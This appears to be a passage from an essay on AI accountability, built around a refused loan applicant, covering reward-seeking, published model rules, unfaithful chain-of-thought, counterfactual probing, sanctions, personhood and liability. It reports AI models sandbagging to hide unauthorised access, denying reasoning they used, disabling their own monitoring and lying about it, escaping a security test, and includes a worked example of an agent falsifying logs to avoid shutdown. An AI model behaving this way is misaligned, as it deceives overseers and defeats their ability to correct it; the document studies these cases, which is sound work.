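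In the more careful model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was much rarer at the start. This remains a hypothesis about real training, and a later experiment counts against any simple version of it. The pseudonymous programmer vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 probably received much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right. If so, reward-seeking depends on how a developer trains a model, and using a grader does not make it inevitable.

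A reward-seeking model does whatever its grader rewards, but that does not necessarily make it accountable. The grader in these experiments is an automated process that cannot ask follow-up questions, and the model can satisfy it by producing work that only looks right. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's answers without authorisation. It then hid this by deliberately submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

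### Rules written in plain language

Some aims are hard to reduce to a score, so developers also write them down. In 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic published a much expanded constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies use these documents to train their models and to explain their intentions to the public.

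Much of each document concerns whose instructions the model should follow. OpenAI sets out a chain of command in which its own most basic rules come first, then the instructions of the deployer (which OpenAI calls the "developer" and Anthropic the "operator"), and then those of the user. Text that the model finds in a web page or an attached file has no authority of its own. Anthropic puts itself, deployers and users in a similar order, but describes this as a difference in trust rather than a strict ranking. It compares the deployer to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without being told why.

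Anthropic also gives users some protections that deployers cannot remove. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, but not to undermine the company's ability to correct or stop it.

Suppose the plumber's bank uses such a model to summarise loan applications for its officers. The bank is the deployer, the loan officer is the user, and the plumber is neither. If she writes "please check my tax return" on her form, the model should treat this as information about her application, not as an instruction. Otherwise, any applicant could write "recommend approval" and expect the model to obey. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of people outside the conversation, but whether the model checks her tax return depends on the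 bank's instructions and the model's own judgement, and she has no way to insist.

She could not change the rules either, because each company writes and revises its own document. Both have released the text for anyone to copy and adapt, but editing a copy has no effect on the model. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and revised some passages in response, and Anthropic sought comments from outside experts. In Bovens's terms this is consultation, because the people who commented could not require either company to accept a change or explain a refusal.

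Publishing a model's rules still helps critics, because without them outsiders often cannot tell whether bad behavior is a malfunction or a policy. When OpenAI's GPT-4o update began flattering users in April 2025, the Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy. Critics could say the model was breaking the company's own rule, and OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery as a matter of taste. When a model follows a published rule and the result is bad, critics know to object to the rule itself.

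Such comparisons work best for specific rules. Anyone can test whether a chatbot claims to be human, but it is much harder to show that a model gave too little weight to a third party's interests, since reasonable people would weigh them differently. Outsiders also usually cannot see the instructions a deployer has added. If the bank told its model to stress irregular income in every summary, the plumber would not learn this from reading Anthropic's constitution.

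The experiment with o3 suggests that a model can absorb information about a rule without acting on it. One set of invented documents described OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, but the late version of the model still broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents also said that the grader rewarded finishing the task. These versions had not received safety training, which is meant to make a model act on such rules. Still, only tests of a model's conduct can provide evidence that it follows a published rule.

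### Who chose the aim, and who could change it

One view is that an objective is never to blame, because somebody chose it. In the health programme, for example, the tool did what its developer had trained it to do, and the harm came from the decision to predict cost. When the developer changed that decision, most of the measured bias went away.

The company chose to predict cost, but cost was the standard target across the industry. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, had compared ten widely used tools by how accurately they predicted it. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison, as the table of targets suggests, while serving the sickest patients better. Those who set the terms on which the company competed therefore share responsibility.

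The opposing view is that people cannot fully answer for an aim they did not choose, and training can produce aims that nobody chose. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem by training agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the environments strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in new ones.

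This weakens the claim that every aim can be traced to a decision, but it does less to excuse the developer. Whoever set up the training put the coin in the same place every time and could have moved it, even though nobody chose "run right" as an aim. Brown and Young's results suggest that such errors follow patterns, which would make them easier to foresee as researchers learn more.

Reward-seeking is a harder case because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, more varied training may not remove it. A model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new situations too. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what graders penalise, which also affects whether retraining can count as a sanction. A developer could truthfully say that it chose a good objective and still got a model with a different aim, but it also chose how to train the model, what to test for and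 whether to release it. A method now exists for measuring reward-seeking during training, so a developer that never looks for it has a weaker excuse. Even a developer with a well-chosen objective or a well-written constitution still owes an account of its decisions about training, testing and release.

The people a system affects are rarely in a position to ask for an account of it. Patients who missed out on the health programme had no obvious way of knowing that a score had counted against them, or that the score predicted their medical bills. The published study did not name the tool or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment. The target came into question because four researchers could examine it using a hospital's data, and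 the developer then chose to cooperate when it could have ignored them.

The plumber might have a strong case that the bank should count her lost work when it decides how cautious to be. To make it, she would first have to find out whether the harm of a wrong refusal was factored into the bank's cut-off or into the weights the software company used in training. If it was factored into the cut-off, the bank could change that the same day. If it was factored into the weights, the bank could tell her that it only applies the score, and the software company could tell her that she is not its customer.

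## Can the AI system itself be held to account?

The bank and the software company can each send the plumber to the other, but it was the system that worked out her score. If the bank replaced it with a language model that could discuss her application, she could put her questions to the model. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) make a similar proposal for software agents that can give accounts of their conduct and demand accounts from other agents. Most existing work treats software only as something for people to inspect. An agent that expected to answer for a task would devote more resources to it and decide in advance what evidence to keep. If it failed, it could point to circumstances outside its control.

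This would help the plumber only if the agent's account were true, or could at least be checked. The forum would also need a sanction that made some difference to an agent.

### Whether a model's explanation is true

Language models produce fluent explanations of their answers, and developers train many of them to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps produced the answer, the plumber could read them and find the mistake.

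In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models explain their answers faithfully. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

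Models can also deny an influence, which is more serious than leaving it out. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden extended the experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in the question. The models denied relying on hints they had demonstrably used, even when the instructions allowed their use.

A model may have no reliable view of its own workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, but it had used a different method. Similarly, a model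 might tell the plumber that her irregular income had counted against her, because loan officers often write that, when the real influence was her postcode.

These experiments used hints that a model could follow without writing anything down. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of a model's reasoning when the model cannot solve the problem without it. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

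Developers can also train a model to report on itself. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-5 follow each answer with a separate statement of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer itself. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The method suits breaches that the model can recognise, so it would help the plumber less if the model could not detect that her postcode had influenced it.

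ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that, in two cases outside such tests, OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said that it had no satisfying explanation. The company could tell that the denial was false only because it had other evidence, which a bank customer questioning an agent would usually lack.

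### Questioning the system with "what if"

Courts don't rely on a witness's word alone. An investigator can rerun a program with one fact changed to see whether it decides differently, which isn't possible with a human witness. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid that turns this into a form of cross-examination.

In one example, two cars crash at a junction. A self-driving car detected that the other car was signalling a right turn, and pulled out without having the right of way. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The self-driving car might have been driving reasonably, since most people would expect a signalling car to turn. It might have been impatient and indifferent to the risk. Or its designer might have built it to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. Asking for an explanation would not distinguish a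 reasonable car from one built to crash, because either could truthfully report that the move seemed safe and would bring it closer to its goal, even though the second car's goal was a collision.

Two hypothetical questions do separate them:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
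| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Built to crash | No | Yes |

The car built to crash waits in the second case to lure the other driver across its path.

The tool answers such questions by proof. It translates the relevant part of the program into a logical formula that covers every way the program could run from the investigator's starting conditions. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then determines whether the car might have stayed put in at least one of the specified situations, or would have stayed put in all of them. If the answer depends on the situation, the solver produces an example, which the investigator can use to choose the next question, as a barrister would.

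Judson and colleagues trained three simulated cars that shared the same code but received different rewards. They penalised the first heavily for crashing, rewarded the second only for speed, and rewarded the third for crashes. Changing the turn signal showed that only the first car might have stayed put. When they then let the other car's position vary, they could distinguish the remaining two, because the second car always moved and the third sometimes waited. Questions about signals took about eight seconds each to answer, and questions about ranges of positions took two to five minutes.

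In the plumber's case, a tribunal could replace her January income with the figure on her tax return and see whether the system's decision changed. It could also ask whether the system would refuse a self-employed applicant with the same debts at every income between £20,000 and £60,000. A proof would cover the whole range, while testing ten incomes might miss a narrow band in which the decision changes.

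But soid needs the program's code and its logs, and somebody has to ensure that they match what was running at the time. Judson and colleagues mention the danger of a "defeat device", software that behaves differently under inspection. The tool also assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's answers often vary even for the same input, and translating its billions of parameters into a formula would be a far larger task than translating the controls of a simulated car.

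An investigator can still run a language model many times with one fact changed and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues did this with their hints and found influences that the models' explanations left out. This method gives statistical evidence about behaviour, which is weaker than proof but does not depend on the model's explanations being accurate.

In this kind of inquiry, the system's behaviour is evidence about somebody else's conduct. Judson and colleagues leave open whether a machine can have intentions. They use words such as "reckless" to describe a pattern of behaviour, and suggest that the pattern should affect how severely a court treats the people or organisation in control of the car.

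### Correcting a system and punishing it

Once a forum has established what a system did, it needs a consequence to impose. A widely shared slide, apparently from an old IBM presentation, reads "A computer can never be held accountable". Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that nearly the opposite is true. Engineers can record everything a program does and change its inner workings after a mistake, neither of which an employer can do with an employee. If a chatbot gives bad advice in a few conversations, engineers can replace it in all of them.

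One of Masley's examples is a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, often driving off before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo carries the company's brand, and even slight bad publicity may cost the company a lot of money. Masley considers social punishment a clumsy way to improve people's behavior, and sees no reason to want it for a machine that engineers can correct directly.

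Part of this argument concerns Waymo the company, which has a reputation to lose, rather than the car. The part about correction is more relevant to the system itself. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, agrees that engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down a system, but objects that they do so after something has gone wrong. A scientist tempted to loosen an accuracy check so that a physics simulation will finish knows that the shortcut could later damage their career, and this affects the decision beforehand. An AI agent doing the same job has no career to damage. It may correctly predict that loosening the check will hide a fault, and still loosen it if finishing is rewarded strongly enough.

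DeBardeleben's leading example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a security test and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Later corrections could not influence any of those actions. DeBardeleben also rejects the description of the agent as "rogue", because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed.

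Masley could reply that training also works in advance. If a developer has penalised a shortcut thousands of times, the model may avoid it without any threat. DeBardeleben compares this to moral education, which societies value but do not rely on alone. The reply is convincing for shortcuts the developer foresaw, but a threat of dismissal also covers conduct nobody thought to forbid, because an employee can work out what the employer would object to.

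The reward-seeking versions of o3 are a partial exception, because training gave them something that functioned like a stake in how they were graded. But such a model has a reason to behave well only where it expects the grader to detect misbehavior.

How much this matters depends on what punishment is for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists four functions of sanctions: deterring misconduct, satisfying people's sense of justice, taking a faulty system out of use and reforming it. DeBardeleben finds the first of these missing. Engineers can remove or reform software more thoroughly than a court can reform a person, which supports Masley. Retribution is harder to make sense of. An angry applicant might be glad that the bank had deleted the model, but if the model cannot suffer or care about its future, the deletion is no loss to it.

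A developer might try to give the system a wish to keep operating, so that the threat of shutdown would influence its choices. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

The threat of shutdown can lead an agent to hide its violations instead of avoiding them. Suppose an agent that processes loan files gains 100 points by skipping an income check, because it finishes sooner, and loses 2,000 if it is shut down. The bank discovers one skipped check in ten and shuts the agent down when it does. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 points, which is more than the 100 it would gain, so the agent does the check. Now suppose it can alter its logs, which loses it 50 points but cuts the chance of discovery to one in a hundred. The expected loss from skipping the check and altering the logs is 50 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 70 points, which is less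 than the 100 it gains, so the agent does both.

The bank could make the threatened loss ten times larger. Skipping the check and hiding it would then lose the agent 250 points, so it would go back to doing the check. But if it misread an income by accident, altering the logs would cut its expected penalty by 1,800 points instead of 180. The more weight the agent puts on survival, the more it gains by concealing accidental mistakes, which the plumber needs the bank to find.

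People also hide mistakes to avoid punishment, and institutions punish them anyway. But an AI agent may have access to the records used to detect its mistakes, and can work faster than anyone reviewing them. DeBardeleben concludes that giving an agent something to lose would deter it only if the system around it imposed sanctions reliably and gave it no new reason to evade control. Few deployments could meet that condition, so DeBardeleben prefers to limit what the agent can do and have a separate process approve its actions. The bank and the software company already have money and reputations to lose, so a threat to them doesn't require a specially designed system.

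### Accountable without being responsible

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a middle position in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that a system can be a moral agent without consciousness, free will or intentions. It must respond to its surroundings, and it must be able to change its own state without outside prompting, change the rules by which it does so, and cause moral good or harm. Such a system can be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it. It is accountable if it is the source of the harm, but responsibility would also require intentions and an understanding of what it was doing. People make a similar distinction when they praise a rescue dog without supposing that it knows the value of a human life.

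Floridi and Sanders also describe corresponding sanctions for the agent. People can monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it without keeping a backup. Under their position, an investigator could conclude that the plumber's scoring system was at fault, and have it changed, without first finding a person who deserved blame. This is useful when many people made small contributions and none could have foreseen the result.

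The drawback is that "accountable" then means much less than it does for Bovens, because an agent can be the source of a harm without explaining anything. Johnson, who also criticised Bovens's definition, objected to treating computers as moral agents in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). On that view, a computer has moral importance because of the intentions of the people who made and use it, so it cannot be an agent separate from those people.

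Floridi and Sanders's approach could justify withdrawing the scoring system the same afternoon. Johnson's would lead the plumber to ask who had decided to use it on the self-employed, and only that inquiry could identify someone who owed her a reason. A regulator could do both, provided it does not treat the withdrawal as sufficient.

### Arresting a ship, and arresting software

A system with no money also cannot compensate her for her lost work. One proposal is to make the system a legal person, like a company, so that it could own assets and people could sue it.

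Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can hold an AI system to account without deciding whether it is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign wherever they are useful. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly to protect it and recognise its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. A society might give an AI system only duties, so that people could sue it but it could not vote.

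Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if the owner does not appear and settle the claim, order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay the claimant. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or halt its software.

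They have in mind an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and continues running after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a claimant would have nobody but the agent to pursue. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not fully solve this, because sponsors can die, disappear or hide.

A ship also differs from software because it is in one place and cannot be copied. Arresting it therefore puts pressure on an absent owner, who loses money every day it stays in port. If a court seized one copy of an agent, someone could start another under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which reappears after shedding its debts. They propose reintroducing scarcity through registration. An agent would need a certificate to trade, which a court could revoke, and the register would record which agents had created which others, to stop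 an agent escaping a sanction through its copies. This would work only if banks and computing suppliers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

The main objection is that personhood for machines could protect the people who profit from them. *Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warned that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone an artificial person injured might have no real remedy. The paper came out shortly after the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea.

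One of Leibo and colleagues' own examples shows how the shield might work. Under Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which an agent would have to hold registered capital or insurance. Suppose the plumber's bank set up its scoring system as a legal person with £10,000, and the system wrongly refused 1,000 tradespeople who each lost £7,000 of work. Together they would have lost £7 million, but they could recover only £10 each, and the bank would keep the profits from its better loans.

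A regulator could require a larger fund, or allow claims against both the fund and the bank. If claims against both were allowed, the fund would add to the claimants' protection, as compulsory car insurance does, and the system would not need to be a person. Personhood is therefore most useful where no owner can be found, and in the plumber's case both organisations are easy to find. Leibo and colleagues are also concerned about owners who can be found but avoid liability by arguing that they could not foresee or control what an agent did. Changing the rules on owners' liability would deal with that more directly than personhood would.

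Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's legislature barred it in 2022, along with personhood for animals and natural features. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers bodies of water, so its government could not grant personhood to a river as New Zealand's did. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop an AI system from serving as a company director or officer, and would place responsibility for the harm it causes on people and organisations.

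Such laws block the shield, but they also make the maritime solution harder to adopt for an agent with no owner. A legislature could still let courts seize an agent's money or software as property without calling the agent a person.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI system a public office. Diella began in January 2025 as a government chatbot. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would handle public procurement. Corruption is a serious problem in Albanian politics, and Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", DW reports.

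Ministers normally answer to parliament, which can question them and vote them out. Diella appeared there on September 18, 2025, as a figure in traditional dress on the chamber's screens. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it told lawmakers, according to DW. Lawmakers had little opportunity to examine the claim, as Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members banged on their tables, the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

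The legal documents were more cautiously worded than the speech, and made Rama, who had announced the new minister, answerable for it. Tirana Times reports that the president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree of September 19 under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, and concludes that Diella was not really part of the government.

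Diella's role in procurement was also narrower than its title suggested. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan for Diella to help write tender requirements, set price limits and check documents. A human expert would review its recommendations at every stage before they became official, and the system would record how each decision was made. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

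The people behind Diella soon had to answer to a body with real powers. In December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including the director general and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which had developed Diella (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes that the agency was still under investigation when Diella completed its first year in office. These allegations concern the agency's own contracts and do not show that Diella favoured any bidder. The actor who supplied Diella's face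 and voice has also sued the government, since suing Diella itself would achieve little.

More than a year after Diella's appointment, the procurement system it was supposed to run is still at an early stage. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama says that work on the new electronic system is ready to begin. Diella is to oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, but decision-making "will remain human". The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). Diella still has its title and introduced the government's new procurement model in a video message (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).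 Rama has also announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join it (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

Some observers in the region worry that political avatars will become scapegoats. One joked to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that governments can "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. Kayser-Bril worries more specifically about corruption that can't be traced. Officials who collude with a bidder risk being caught, but if software that nobody can audit chose the winners, an insider could change its code or corrupt its training data without leaving a trace. The planned human review and decision records would reduce that risk if they worked. A company that lost a tender unfairly would still gain nothing by questioning Diella. It would need to know who had set the criteria and who could alter the software, and the agency that prosecutors are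 investigating would hold much of that information.

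## Can developers and deployers answer for what the system decides?

The company that lost a tender would get further by questioning the agency that built Diella, and the plumber by questioning her bank. Most people assume that organisations answer for the tools they use. If a haulage firm's lorry sheds its load, the firm has to deal with the injured motorist, regardless of which strap failed.

A Canadian tribunal took the same approach to a chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its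 agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal could easily identify who should answer the claim because one company ran the website, set the fare policy and kept the money. Most automated decisions involve several companies, and each may have a plausible reason to say another is responsible.

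### Four barriers and a sink

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders them for machine learning.

The best-known obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. At the software company, one team chooses the loan records and decides what the system should predict. Another picks a type of model and trains it, a third compares the trained versions and keeps the one with the best average score, and others monitor it after release. If the system treats seasonal earners badly, the cause may lie with any of these teams, or with two choices that were harmless on their own. The company may also have started from a model that someone else trained. Such a model is designed for many purposes, so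 if its developer has said little about whether it suits the buyer's particular use, the developer and the buyer can blame each other.

When the work is divided among companies, each one knows only some of the risks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows how it tends to fail but not how customers will use it. A bank knows how it will use the system but may never hear about the failures, often because its suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks appear only when components from different companies are combined, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

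Nissenbaum's second barrier is treating software errors, or "bugs", as unavoidable and nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical system will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can call the miss a bug. If the patient rejects that, the developer can reply that the system is working as promised, since 6% of its answers were always going to be wrong. Both replies leave out people's decision to release a system with that error rate and let doctors rely on it.

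The promised error rate then becomes a scapegoat, and scapegoating is the third barrier. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which responded to evidence of racial bias in COMPAS by saying that mathematical measures of fairness conflict. The measures do conflict, as the example of the two groups of defendants showed, but the company still chose which one to satisfy. People can be scapegoats too. Carmakers have blamed drivers for misusing driver-assistance features, and an employer can blame the employee who approved a system's recommendation.

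The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in licences and terms of service. Some also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine a system. The other barriers involve uncertainty about what caused a harm, whereas companies create this one by arranging not to pay for the harm their products do.

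Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes a related arrangement, the "accountability sink". An organisation hands a decision to a rule book, a standard procedure or a computer system. Customers can then reach only people who cannot change the decision, and their complaints never get to those who can. The clerk who could see the plumber's score but not alter it was part of such a sink. A single organisation can create one without its managers intending to. The managers suffer from it too, because they don't receive the complaints that would have told them about the error.

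Cooper and colleagues do not think any of these barriers is permanent. Many computer scientists came to treat discrimination by their systems as a fault that developers should find and fix, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable bug. Similarly, the bank could restore accountability by letting the clerk send a disputed score to someone with authority to override it.

### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

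In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, even with great care, and in that case neither deserves the blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought that society must either accept such gaps or give up machines of this kind.

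The many-hands problem makes a culprit hard to find, whereas Matthias's argument implies that there may not be one. His argument applies well to the company that accidentally trained a model on insecure code before anyone knew of the wider effect.

Such a company would have a much weaker excuse today, because the effect is public knowledge. Companies can also foresee that a system will make errors without foreseeing which ones. The plumber's bank could not have predicted that its software would misread her January, but anyone who buys an untested scoring system can predict that it will misjudge somebody. Matthias's argument is therefore a stronger defence against blame for a particular error than against blame for using the system without checks.

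Reed and colleagues report that the Mills Review, conducted for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2026, warned that the regulator might be unable to find a responsible party when an AI system makes a decision. They think AI agents will make this worse. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and may recruit other agents to help. Firms have always answered for their employees, but an agent differs from an employee because it does not reason as a person does and may tolerate risks that the firm would not.

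### Liability without blame

The main reply to Matthias is that the law can make someone pay without blaming them. Under strict liability, a company compensates the people it harms whether or not it was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Neither rule requires the company to have foreseen the particular harm or to have been able to stop it at that moment. A computer science professor interviewed for a 2026 study compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog.

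Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms with many contributors. Without it, they argue, the harm is treated as bad luck and the victim bears the cost. A strict rule moves the cost to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives them a reason to take more care.

Suppose the software company could fix its handling of seasonal income for £20,000, and the error costs ten applicants a year £7,000 each. If only one of the ten can prove that the company was careless, the company pays £7,000 a year and saves money in the first year by leaving the error alone. Under strict liability it would owe £70,000 a year. Even if only three of the ten made a claim, it would pay £21,000, more than the repair would cost.

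Reed and colleagues caution that responsibility for agents and machines usually still depends partly on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took, which weakens this reply. Vicarious liability also normally requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, and a scoring system is neither an employee nor capable of committing one. Courts or legislatures would have to extend the rule by analogy. That is a reason to write new rules, but it does not show that the gap is unavoidable.

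Payment can also take the place of an explanation. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, which means compensating a victim, from accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for what happened. A strictly liable bank could send the plumber a cheque for £7,000 without finding out what had gone wrong, and record the cost alongside its losses from card fraud. In Bovens's terms, the plumber would have obtained a consequence without an account. That might satisfy her, but the next self-employed applicant would be no better off until compensation cost the bank enough to make it fix the problem.

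### An agent with no visible owner

All these rules need a defendant, and Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements don't have one. They claim that certain combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability "conceptually unachievable regardless of effort", whereas most writers treat failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

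The researchers searched a database and found 472 publications. After screening these and following up references, they analysed 15 papers. They then reread 27 interviews they had already conducted with AI professionals, 13 technical, 7 legal and 7 concerned with AI's social effects. From the papers and interviews, they drew up 20 conditions that undermine accountability and a diagnostic question for each, such as whether an outcome can be traced to a particular decision or person. One condition, that people who build AI systems are unaware of the standards that apply to them, came up often in the interviews but never in the papers.

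The team tried out the questions on an incident involving OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on personal computers. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), an OpenClaw agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library, on February 9, 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request two days later because the project does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of insecurity and of protecting his territory.

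The agent had accounts on several sites and described itself as a coding specialist, much as a person would. For more than a week, nobody could identify the operator who had started it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case. Companies and volunteers had supplied the model, the agent software and its plug-ins. The software's licence disclaimed all liability, and the agent could rewrite the file that described its own character. The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

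The count of 17 is limited evidence because the team relied on three public documents about one case, and chose what they describe as the most autonomous agent system publicly documented. They also give the companies' own terms too much weight in some answers. A licence can limit what the person who accepts it may claim, but Shambaugh had not accepted any terms, so the disclaimer would not by itself defeat a claim by him.

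"Unachievable" also does not follow in the ordinary sense of the word. Nguyen and colleagues mean that no effort can succeed under the current arrangement, which a new law would be meant to change. Later in the paper, they rank their conditions by how hard they are to remedy. Some can be addressed with existing measures, such as naming a responsible manager. Most would require new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Only a few cannot be remedied at all, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Those few prevent the agent from answering for itself but do not prevent its operator from answering, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that a law could make people liable regardless of fault.

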